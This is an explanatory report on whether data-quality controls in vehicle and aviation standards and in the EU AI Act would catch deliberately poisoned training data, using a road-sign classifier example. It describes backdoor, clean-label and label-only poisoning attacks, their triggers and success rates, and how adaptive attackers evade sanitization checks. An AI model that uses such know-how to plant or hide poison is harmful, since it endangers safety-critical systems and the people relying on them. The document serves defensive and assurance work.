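# Whether data-quality controls catch deliberately poisoned training data

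## How accidental defects and deliberate poisoning differ

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. Standards for road vehicles and aviation already require developers of safety-critical systems to show that their training data are accurate, complete and representative. The drafters of these standards mainly had accidental defects in mind, such as wrong labels, missing conditions and unbalanced samples. A data-quality control is a check or procedure meant to find or prevent such defects. Whether these controls would also catch poisoned data depends on how deliberate defects differ from accidental ones.

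### Supervised training and its ordinary defects

In supervised training, a developer gives an algorithm many samples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's mistakes on those samples. The developer then tests the model on samples held back from training. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right.

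Suppose a carmaker needs a classifier that identifies the type of road sign in a camera image. The company buys 50,000 photographs from a supplier, who took some of them, copied others from the web and paid crowd workers to label them all. Nobody at the carmaker has looked at more than a fraction of them.

Some labels will be wrong, which researchers call label noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes three kinds by what the chance of an error depends on. If workers occasionally select the wrong label by accident, every photograph has the same chance of error. If they often confuse 60 and 80 speed limit signs but never mistake a stop sign, the chance depends on the true class. If snow hides half of one sign, the chance depends on the image as well.

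Other accidental defects leave every label correct. A dataset has a gap when it has no samples of some condition, such as signs at night in rain. It is biased when its proportions are distorted, for example when nine in ten photographs come from one country.

### Poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything, and developers can usually detect it from ordinary performance figures because the drop is large. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour (the backdoor) that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern (the trigger). Targeted and backdoor poisoning can leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, so a good test result is weak evidence that a model is free of them.

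In the best-known backdoor experiment, *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 US traffic-sign images and added copies of stop signs that bore a small sticker and the label "speed limit". When the sticker was a yellow square, the trained model classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. The team then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

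The averages hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the poisoned model classified 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the unpoisoned model. A developer who compared accuracy class by class would have had a reason to look further, but only with an unpoisoned model for comparison, which a buyer of suspect data normally doesn't have. Gu and colleagues also let their attacker control the training itself, which gave the attacker more power than a data supplier has.

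### Who could insert what

The stickered stop signs are dirty-label poison, meaning that the samples are altered and also carry a wrong label. Anyone who opens one of the images sees a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, point out that visual inspection or an automatic classifier run on the data before training can expose such samples.

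They therefore tried clean-label poison, altered samples whose labels a human reviewer would accept as correct. In their test on German traffic signs, they took images from one class, such as the 50 km/h limit, and added a faint wave pattern to a fifth of them, leaving the correct labels unchanged. The trained network classified ordinary signs of every class with more than 95% accuracy, but it misclassified several other signs as the 50 km/h limit when they carried the pattern. The attack was weaker than dirty-label poisoning. It needed more altered samples, and in many cases the pattern had to be stronger at test time than in training. On handwritten digits, the success rate fell quickly once less than a fifth of the target class carried the pattern.

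Correct labels make the attack harder because, if the model can already recognise the sign by its shape and numerals, learning the pattern does little to improve its predictions during training. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Madry found that a standard trigger on correctly labelled images did not work. They had to alter the images so that the natural features became harder to learn from, while the label still looked right to a person.

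Label-only poisoning changes the labels and leaves the samples untouched. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changed 1,000 labels, chosen by optimisation, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The trained model misclassified 99.4% of images that carried the trigger, although no training image had contained it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8%. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels and got 99.7% with one trigger. With another trigger they got only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha, Hayase and Oh had reported, so the method is less dependable than the 99.4% result suggests.

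Which of these a person can insert depends on that person's place in the supply of data:

- An annotator controls labels and nothing else, which is enough for label-only poison. Jha and colleagues note that crowd platforms draw on anonymous workers of uneven quality, so a colluding group can hide among the careless. A shared model that produces labels automatically occupies the same position.
- A data supplier controls both images and labels and can insert any kind of poison. In the road-sign example the supplier's staff, or an intruder on its servers, could do the same.
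- The owner of a web page controls the image but usually not the label. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets that consist of links to images with stored captions. Some of the linked domains had expired, and anyone could buy them. For $60, they calculated, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million image links. The caption stays fixed, so an owner who leaves the sign recognisable and adds a faint pattern produces clean-label poison.

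Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them. These cases are weak evidence of how often purchased image sets contain poisoned data.

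### Chance against choice

A tired crowd worker and a bribed one can produce exactly the same wrong label, but the errors arise differently. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes noise from poisoning in two ways. Under noise, chance decides which samples can be corrupted and there is no budget, whereas a poisoner chooses the samples and has a budget for corrupting them. The poisoner can also find out what the checks measure and make the samples pass, which matters at least as much for data-quality controls. Accidental errors, such as a mislabeled road sign covered in snow, may also get past a reviewer, but they do not depend on what the reviewer looks for.

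Learning theory gives some idea of the size of the difference. Take a task with two labels and let chance flip each label with probability η. A model with true error rate R then disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

When η is below one half, this figure rises with R, so better models still look better on average. More data can make up for the noise.

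In a model called malicious noise, chance still picks the positions, but an adversary can replace both the image and the label at each one. Diochnos presents a proof, due to Kearns and Li, that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). Suppose two candidate rules agree on a common sign and disagree on a rare one, which makes up a share ε of all signs. To get below ε, the algorithm must classify the rare sign correctly. The adversary uses every opportunity to show that sign with the wrong label, so honest examples of it arrive at rate (1 − η)ε and false ones at rate η. At η = ε/(1 + ε) the two rates are equal, so the data look the same whichever rule is true, and more data doesn't help. For a target error of 1%, the limit on η is about 0.99%, compared with nearly 50% for random flips. This limit is for the worst-case distribution of signs, and a real dataset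 may tolerate considerably more.

Even this adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare it with one who sees the whole clean dataset first and then picks what to corrupt. For learners that do not randomise their decisions, this choice roughly doubles the best achievable worst-case error, from η/(1 − η) to 2η. For fast algorithms that must cope with every distribution of inputs, they prove that tasks learnable under one adversary remain learnable under the other. If the distribution is fixed, they construct tasks where the noise rates that fast algorithms can tolerate differ by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

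Experiments support the theory. Carlini and colleagues observe that large networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, while earlier experiments on uncurated data planted errors or backdoors at poison rates as low as 0.001%. The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, so a rate of 0.001% in a set of 400 million images means 4,000 poisoned images.

An attacker's freedom to make samples pass matters most for data sanitization, the removal of suspicious samples before training. According to NIST, sanitization relies on poisoned samples typically differing from ordinary ones. Many methods look for that difference in a feature space, a numerical representation of the samples that usually comes from a neural network. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to try to make that difference disappear. Accidental defects are not designed to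 evade detection, so a control's record of catching them is little evidence of how well it would catch an adaptive attack.

### How to score a check

To score a check, an experimenter needs a dataset in which the poisoned samples are known. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Unlike the other two, precision depends on what share of the dataset is poisoned.

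In the carmaker example, a check with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate screens 50,000 photographs. The poison is either 1,500 samples, the number Dey and Islam used, or 50.

| | 1,500 poisoned | 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 3% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned samples flagged | 1,350 | 45 |
| Good samples flagged | 2,425 | about 2,498 |
| Precision | about 36% | about 1.8% |

The check has the same error rates in both columns, but roughly one in three flagged photographs is poisoned in the first, compared with one in 56 in the second. For half of the flagged photographs to be poisoned when there are 50 poisoned samples, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper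 on detecting network intrusions and finds that it still applies.

How much low precision hurts depends on what the carmaker does with the flags. Deleting everything flagged removes about 5% of the data, including 45 of the 50 poisoned samples, which may be acceptable unless the good samples lost are the rare night-time signs. The flags are nearly useless for telling whether an attack has taken place. A clean dataset would produce about 2,500 of them and the lightly poisoned one about 2,543, but chance alone moves the total by about 49 either way if false alarms are independent.

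A check often gives each sample a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers summarise the resulting ranking in one number, such as AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and guessing gives a value equal to the poison rate. Treated as a two-level score, the carmaker's check has an AUROC of 0.925 in both columns of the table, while its AUPRC drops from about 0.32 to about 0.016. AUPRC therefore reflects a reviewer's workload better when poison is rare. However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which suits some uses but not others.

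None of these figures measures whether the model is safe. To test that, experimenters train a model on the data that remains after the check and measure the attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate needs a baseline because a model can make the same errors without being poisoned. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on entirely clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, because it confuses the two animals, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer.

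### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether ordinary controls catch poison. Standards specify what a developer has to demonstrate, but not whether the demonstration would expose an attacker. Calculation and theory can prove that a given statistic cannot detect a given change in any dataset that meets the assumptions. Controlled experiments can measure recall and attack success rates because the experimenter planted the poison, but only for the attacks and datasets tried. Measurements of real data pipelines show what filters keep and discard at full scale, where nobody knows the true amount of poison. An assurance argument, a structured case in which a developer gives evidence for each claim that a system is acceptably safe, lets a reviewer check whether a clean data-quality report supports the conclusion the developer draws from it.

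## What ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 5259 and EASA guidance require of training data

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles, so it would apply to the carmaker and its 50,000 road-sign photographs. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with some situation. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how to argue that a particular system is safe. Clause 11 deals with data.

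ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) is more general and applies to organisations of any type. Its second part, ISO/IEC 5259-2, is about measuring data quality. ISO sells both documents, and the free previews stop before the detailed text on data.

The aviation guidance is free and more specific. In March 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not binding, but EASA may refer to it in certification projects. It consists of numbered objectives, many followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", a way for the applicant to show that it has met the objective.

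EASA has since published two more proposals. NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) says that proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (June 2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still places controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness under AI assurance, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they protected their datasets. The objective numbers DA-04, DM-04 and DM-07 are from Issue 02.

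### Deciding what the data must be like

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the dataset lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800. The team, all engineers at Qualcomm, sets out six phases:

1. In requirements development, the developer writes down what the data must contain, such as a minimum number of signs at night.
2. In design, the developer plans where the samples will come from and what information will accompany them.
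3. Implementation is the work of collecting, generating and labelling the samples.
4. In verification, the developer confirms that the dataset meets the written requirements.
5. In validation, the developer confirms that the dataset is suitable for its intended use.
6. Maintenance keeps the dataset current once vehicles are on the road.

Verification compares the data with the requirements, so it misses defects that no requirement covers. Dataset safety analysis is meant to reduce that risk, and it takes up about six of the sixteen pages of clause 11, more than any other step. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO recommends analysing the requirements, the design and the implementation, and developers add new requirements for any deficiencies they find.

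The Qualcomm team discusses four established methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. For the road signs, "no" might lead them to ask whether any photographs show snow. Fault tree analysis starts from a dangerous event, such as a car driving past a stop sign, and traces it back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a fault in one step of collection or labelling and traces its effect on the system. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system that may each work correctly.

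All four depend on what the analysts think to ask. The method allows an analyst applying "wrong" to a label to write down "the supplier changes labels on purpose", but the examples Abbaspour and colleagues give are accidental defects, such as missing night-time pedestrians, labelling errors and shifts in the data. ISO describes the safety analysis of the whole AI system as "focused on insufficiencies".

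Further requirements come from the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine (accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability) but explain only completeness and independence in detail. EASA defines several of the others for aviation, though ISO may use the same words a little differently.

In EASA's scheme the developer begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system should work. Objective DA-03 asks for its parameters, such as brightness or weather, and their ranges. Objective DA-04 then asks for data quality requirements (DQRs), which state the properties a dataset must have. At a minimum they cover:

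- relevance to the intended use;
- the ability to determine where the data came from;
- the annotation process;
- format, accuracy and resolution;
- traceability from origin to final use;
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission;
- completeness and representativeness;
- independence of the training, validation and test sets.

EASA took an industry standard for aeronautical data, ED-76A, as the starting point for the detailed attributes. It expects stricter data quality requirements (DQRs) for more critical systems. An applicant who outsources labelling must decide which DQRs the supplier has to meet. EASA refers applicants to separate objectives in the paper for deliberate corruption.

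### Turning a requirement into a measurement

The quality model in ISO/IEC 5259-2 links general qualities of data, such as accuracy and completeness, to numbers. It calls these qualities characteristics and lists 23 of them, from which each organisation selects the ones it needs. A requirement describes what the data must be like for a given use and includes acceptance criteria. A measure is a variable whose value comes from measuring the data, and a data quality report compares the results with the requirements.

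The developer calculates a measure by applying a formula, called a measurement function, to one or more quantities, called quality measure elements. The simple measures below illustrate how this might work for the road-sign photographs, but the formulas in clause 6 of the standard may differ.

- **Completeness of labels** is one minus the number of empty label fields divided by the number of photographs. If 250 of the 50,000 photographs have no label, the result is 99.5%.
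- **Accuracy of labels** is the number of correct labels divided by the number reviewed. If experts check a random sample of 1,000 and find 20 errors, the result is 98%.
- **Balance between classes** is the number of photographs in the smallest class divided by the number in the largest. With 400 photographs of one sign and 8,000 of another, the result is 0.05.

A small amount of poison would barely change such a figure, as the accuracy example shows. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs carry dirty-label poison, a random sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average. Finding it lowers the measured accuracy from 98% to 97.9%. That photograph is counted in the same way as the other 20 errors, so nobody could tell from the reported number that it should be treated differently.

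Abbaspour and colleagues work through several requirements with pass and fail criteria. Under one, a dataset must have at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with 11,000 annotations passes, while one with 11,000 images and 9,500 annotations fails. The check is meant to catch images that missed the annotation step. It only counts annotations, so a dataset in which every label is wrong would also pass, and the developer needs other requirements to cover correctness.

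Another requirement limits how much of a pedestrian may be hidden from view. A sample with 70.0% of the pedestrian hidden passes, and one with 70.1% fails. A sample at 70.0% also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly. This check does cover whether an annotation is correct, but it still depends on a reliable way to establish the true value.

### Wrong labels and unusual values

For data accuracy and correctness, EASA asks the applicant to identify errors and bias, then remove unwanted bias and control the variance of the data. The means of compliance for objective DM-07 lists six sources of trouble, to which the road-sign dataset adds obvious examples:

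- errors already present in the source, such as missing entries in the supplier's database;
- sensor errors, such as a bias that arises because the supplier's camera differs from the one in the car;
- errors from relying on a single source, such as one supplier who photographed only one region;
- errors from sampling, such as choosing too many photographs from motorways;
- errors that people or tools introduce while cleaning the data or removing supposed outliers;
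- annotation errors, especially in manual work.

A bribed annotator would produce the last kind of error, so a thorough label review could catch dirty-label poison, even though EASA wrote the list for data correctness in general. The same review would miss clean-label poison. EASA asks for special attention to labels but doesn't prescribe a review procedure in that passage. The usual check is to have a second person relabel a sample and compare the results. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe an automated check, built on the image models SAM and OpenCLIP, that helps locate annotation errors.

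Objective DM-04 covers data cleaning before training. The applicant harmonises formats, fills in missing values, corrects erroneous ones and manages outliers, which are samples far from the rest. Applicants may keep outliers, cap extreme values or "sometimes" remove them, depending on the effect on the DQRs. Caution about removal makes sense for safety, since a photograph of a sign half covered by snow may be an outlier but necessary for training. A developer can therefore comply with DM-04 while knowingly leaving unusual samples in the training set.

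EASA's guidance on defining the ODD also mentions detecting and removing inliers. In statistics, an inlier is usually a wrong value that lies within the normal range, such as a temperature of 15°C recorded on a day when it was 5°C. A check for extreme values alone will miss it. The passage describes no method for finding inliers, although a well-made poisoned sample would resemble an inlier more than an outlier.

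### Completeness

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset is complete under ISO/PAS 8800 if the developer has filled in all the required data elements, including metadata, and the data cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A dataset is incomplete if it has no night images for a system that will operate at night, or only a few images of obstacles close to the vehicle.

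An applicant can look for such gaps by dividing the operating space into cells and counting the samples in each, a method EASA gives as an example under DM-07. Each ODD parameter is one dimension, and the applicant decides how finely to divide it. Suppose the carmaker uses three lighting conditions, four types of weather, five distance ranges and ten regions. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 600 cells, with an average of 83 photographs each. If a cell is empty, perhaps snow at night at long range in one region, the carmaker knows to collect more photographs of those conditions.

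The result depends heavily on the choice of parameters. If the carmaker adds three parameters and divides each into five ranges, there are 75,000 cells, and at least a third must be empty because there are only 50,000 photographs. With too few parameters, a large cell can hide a gap in the data. EASA also points out that developers often lack reliable information on how conditions are distributed within the ODD, which makes it hard to decide how many samples a cell needs.

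EASA names other methods from MLEAP, a two-year research project that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out for the agency. Principal component analysis compresses many measurements of each sample into two or three coordinates, which an expert can plot. Dense clusters may indicate too many similar samples, and empty areas may indicate missing ones. For data with few features, a graph-based analysis shows which combinations of feature values account for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the samples. If a few combinations account for most of the data, the dataset is unbalanced.

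The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) tested methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data, first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones and on aviation tasks. It identified more than 15 factors that influence these two properties, but no method it tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods gave some useful results for tables and images but none for numerical representations of speech. The consortium concludes that no single method is enough and that all of them require rigorous expert analysis. A developer's claim that a dataset is complete therefore rests partly on expert judgement.

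### Representativeness

EASA defines representativeness as independent sampling from the input space according to the right distribution, so a dataset that includes every condition can still be unrepresentative if the proportions are wrong. For simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests three statistical tests of whether the data fit an expected distribution. A Z-test compares an average or a proportion with its expected value, a chi-square test compares counts across categories, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

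Suppose the carmaker expects its cars to see 70% of signs in daylight, 20% at dusk or dawn and 10% at night. In 50,000 photographs it should then have about 35,000, 10,000 and 5,000. If the actual counts are 37,000, 9,500 and 3,500, the chi-square statistic is

(2,000² / 35,000) + (500² / 10,000) + (1,500² / 5,000) ≈ 589.

For three categories the usual 5% threshold is 5.99, so the test rejects the fit. Most of the total comes from the missing night photographs, so the carmaker knows to collect more of them.

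Such parameters describe only a small part of an image. EASA warns that tests on them may be too shallow for images, and notes that nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative is a discriminator, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. To verify the discriminator, the applicant shows that it returns high probabilities for suitable datasets and low ones for unsuitable datasets. This verification is easier because it requires no labels, but it therefore does not test whether the labels are correct.

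MLEAP contributed two more methods. Entropy-based analysis is meant to find regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably contains too few samples of them. Sample-wise similarity analysis compares one dataset with another, for example to check whether the training set resembles the test set. If both come from the same supplier, a close match may only show that they have the same faults.

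EASA wants evidence of representativeness because the developer uses test results to predict performance in service. The difference between error during development and error in operation is the generalisation gap. For a model trained on n samples, EASA gives a bound from learning theory that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n].

Here d, the VC dimension, measures the variety of rules the type of model can represent. With n = 50,000, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 30 percentage points. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large models such as neural networks.

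The probability in the bound assumes that datasets are drawn at random from the input space. A poisoner who adds chosen samples breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies, even with a tighter formula. The assumption also fails if a supplier takes most of its photographs on sunny days, but the carmaker knows in advance that lighting and weather matter, so a test for them can reveal the supplier's mistake.

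### Independence, integrity and traceability

A model may memorise its training samples, so developers need separate data to test it. For safety-related systems, EASA asks that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 treats independence more broadly and also considers leakage through shared sources and collection methods. Two consecutive video frames are different data points but almost the same picture, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set inflates the test score. To find such pairs, developers can compare perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe research on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 driving datasets, in which performance dropped significantly when the training and test data came from different places.

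A random split can satisfy EASA's rule and still hide dirty-label poison. If 1,500 of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs are poisoned and it sets aside a random fifth for testing, about 300 poisoned photographs go into the test set. When the model classifies a stickered stop sign in one of them as a speed-limit sign, its answer matches the poisoned label and is marked correct. A test set from a different supplier would avoid this problem, but it would probably contain no stickered signs, so it would not reveal the backdoor either.

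EASA defines integrity as assurance that data has not been corrupted during storage, processing or transmission. A typical check compares checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, before and after a transfer. If the original checksum is trustworthy, the comparison reveals later changes to the file, whether accidental or deliberate. It cannot reveal a label that was already wrong when the carmaker calculated the checksum.

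For traceability, the applicant must be able to trace the dataset back to its source data through every intermediate version and show that each operation is reproducible. This is meant to prevent errors that enter during cleaning or conversion and that nobody can later locate. When data come from outside, EASA allows the applicant to treat a later stage as the origin if it explains how the source was managed up to that point. The carmaker could choose the day of delivery as the origin, but it would then have to explain what happened to the photographs while the supplier copied them from the web and sent them to crowd workers.

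EASA also asks for confidence that data apply to the period of intended use. It calls this property timeliness, which seems close to ISO's temporality. Photographs of signs that a country has since redesigned would not meet this requirement. The nearest example for verifiability in Abbaspour and colleagues is a review of the written requirements, in which reviewers check whether each one is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable.

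The table pairs each property with a typical check. Some checks are examples from EASA or from Abbaspour and colleagues, and others are common practice.

| Property | Typical check | Defect targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and correctness | Label a sample again and compare the results | Wrong labels, sensor errors, mistakes in cleaning |
| Normal range of values | Find samples far from the rest, then keep, cap or remove them | Faulty readings and entry errors |
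| Completeness | Count empty fields, and count samples in each cell of the ODD | Missing labels and missing conditions |
| Representativeness | Test the fit between the data and the expected operating conditions | Distorted proportions |
| Balance | Compare the number of samples in each class | Classes with too few samples |
| Independence | Search for identical or similar samples in the training and test sets | Leakage that inflates test scores |
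| Integrity | Compare checksums before and after storage or transfer | Corruption in storage, processing or transmission |
| Traceability | Follow samples back to their source and repeat each operation | Unknown origin and unrecorded changes |
| Temporality or timeliness | Compare the age of the data with the period of use | Outdated samples |
| Verifiability | Review whether each requirement has a clear pass criterion | Requirements that nobody can test |

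## Where the standards place deliberate poisoning

EASA and the EU's legislators treat poisoning as an attack and put it under cybersecurity, and the road-vehicle standards similarly separate insufficiencies from attacks. One could still argue that the data-quality clauses already cover deliberate poisoning, because the properties in the table above describe the state of a dataset, whatever caused it. For example, a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign breaks an accuracy requirement whether the worker mislabelled it by mistake or on purpose.

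### The note under DA-04

EASA notes under objective DA-04, on data quality requirements, that the objectives on intentional corruption, or "data set poisoning", are in section C.6.1, on organisations. Section C.2.3, on information security, contains more objectives that bear on poisoning. The data checks described so far are in section C.3.1, on learning assurance.

The one remaining link between the two subjects is objective DA-02, under which the applicant writes down the information security requirements for the machine-learning component alongside its safety and functional requirements. If a security analysis of the road-sign dataset found that no single supplier should provide all the photographs of stop signs, that would become a requirement, and the developer would have to verify it. Without the security analysis, the developer would have no such requirement to verify.

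In the note, EASA describes data set poisoning as "unauthorised alterations of the data sets", which fits an intruder who edits files on the supplier's server. It fits a bribed crowd worker less well, because the supplier authorised that worker to enter labels and there was no earlier, correct label to alter. In the section on information security, EASA describes poisoning more broadly, as an attacker altering data to change the algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction, and does not mention authorisation. Together, the two passages probably cover the bribed worker. An applicant who relied on the narrower wording could leave out annotators and suppliers, who are best placed to insert poison.

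### What IS-01 to IS-03 ask for

Since a 2020 decision, EASA's certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft have included objectives on safety risks from information security threats. The applicant assesses the risks, reduces them to an acceptable level and verifies that the measures work. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 apply the same steps to machine learning.

Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety for each AI-based system and its datasets. EASA suggests considering poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks. In an evasion attack, small changes to an input cause a large change in the output. In an oracle attack, someone sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the answers, which can help to prepare a poisoning attack. For a longer list of threats, EASA refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

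Under IS-02, the applicant should document how it will reduce the risks it has identified. It should add security controls specific to machine learning to its existing ones, such as those listed in ENISA's report. EASA remarks that these "appear to be in line with some of the learning assurance objectives", but doesn't say which controls match which objectives. The requirements in DA-04 on the origin of data and protection against corruption are plausible candidates, since a record of who supplied each photograph would be useful for both learning assurance and security. EASA's cautious remark is the closest it comes to accepting data-quality work as protection against poisoning.

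IS-03 requires the applicant to show that the controls are effective, and this is where the evidence differs most from a data-quality report. For DM-07, the carmaker would check whether its photographs meet the data quality requirements. If it had named label review as a control against poisoning, IS-03 would require it to show that label review stops poisoning. EASA doesn't prescribe a method. The carmaker could, for example, add poisoned examples to the data itself and count how many the reviewers find.

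Suppose it adds the wrong label to 50 stickered stop signs among the 50,000 photographs, and experts review a random 1,000. Each poisoned photograph has a 98% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that all 50 are outside it is about

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Even reviewers who recognise every wrong label would miss the attack more than a third of the time, and they would never find clean-label poison with a pattern too faint to see. DM-07 does not require the carmaker to test label review against an attack, so the carmaker could pass it without learning this.

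EASA gives one example of a technique for checking a model's robustness against poisoning before it enters service, a backdoor detector called STRIP. STRIP examines how the trained model responds to altered inputs. Because it tests the model and its inputs rather than the training set, even the best dataset documentation would not replace it.

EASA writes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Systems should therefore be able to fail "safely and securely" during an unforeseen attack. IS-03 calls for an acceptable level of risk rather than proof that the data contain no poison.

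Two scales also set the required rigour. The data objectives depend on the assurance level that the safety assessment gives the component. In domains that use security assurance levels, such as product certification, the IS objectives depend on those levels instead. Depending on the level, an applicant must satisfy an objective, satisfy it with independence, or negotiate it with the authority. The same dataset could therefore face demanding data-quality checks and a less demanding security assessment.

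### What ORG-02 adds

An applicant carries out IS-01 to IS-03 for a particular system. ORG-02 applies to the organisation, which should continuously assess information security risks in the design, production and operation of a machine-learning application. EASA suggests that the organisation consider unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets. Including the test set is sensible, because someone who can alter both the training and test data can make a backdoored model look accurate.

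EASA wrote ORG-02 to prepare organisations for two EU regulations on information security, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, which EASA says became applicable on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026 respectively. In its introduction to the ORG provisions, EASA writes that compliance will require organisations to manage information security during design, production and operation, and it gives data poisoning during development as an example. The aviation organisations covered by these regulations therefore already have a legal duty that, as EASA reads it, extends to poisoning, while the detailed data quality requirements in DA-04 are still guidance.

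ORG-05 could help because it calls for a process through which suppliers, users and workers can report vulnerabilities, risks or bias in an AI-based system. A crowd worker offered money for wrong labels could at least report the offer, provided that the process covered the supplier's workers.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes the same division in law for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 covers data governance and does not mention attackers. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It also covers practices such as recording the data's origin, labelling, cleaning, and examining the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. EASA quotes an item that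 matches this bias examination in its slides on NPA 2025-07.

The EU AI Act covers deliberate poisoning in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning.

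A set of mislabeled photographs of stickered stop signs could fall under both Article 10 and Article 15(5). Clean-label poison is harder to place under Article 10, because its labels are correct and its photographs may be relevant and add variety to the data. A provider could argue in good faith that such a dataset meets the wording of Article 10, so Article 15(5) is the clearer basis for requiring protection.

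The Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, by amending the safety laws that already govern them. The amendments require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on AI. Article 108 makes this change for aviation. EASA's NPA 2025-07 responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 10 and 15, so the final aviation specifications should reflect the subjects of both articles.

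### The draft European standards

European standards bodies are writing standards to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, May 2026) contains cybersecurity specifications that support Article 15(5). A separate draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets.

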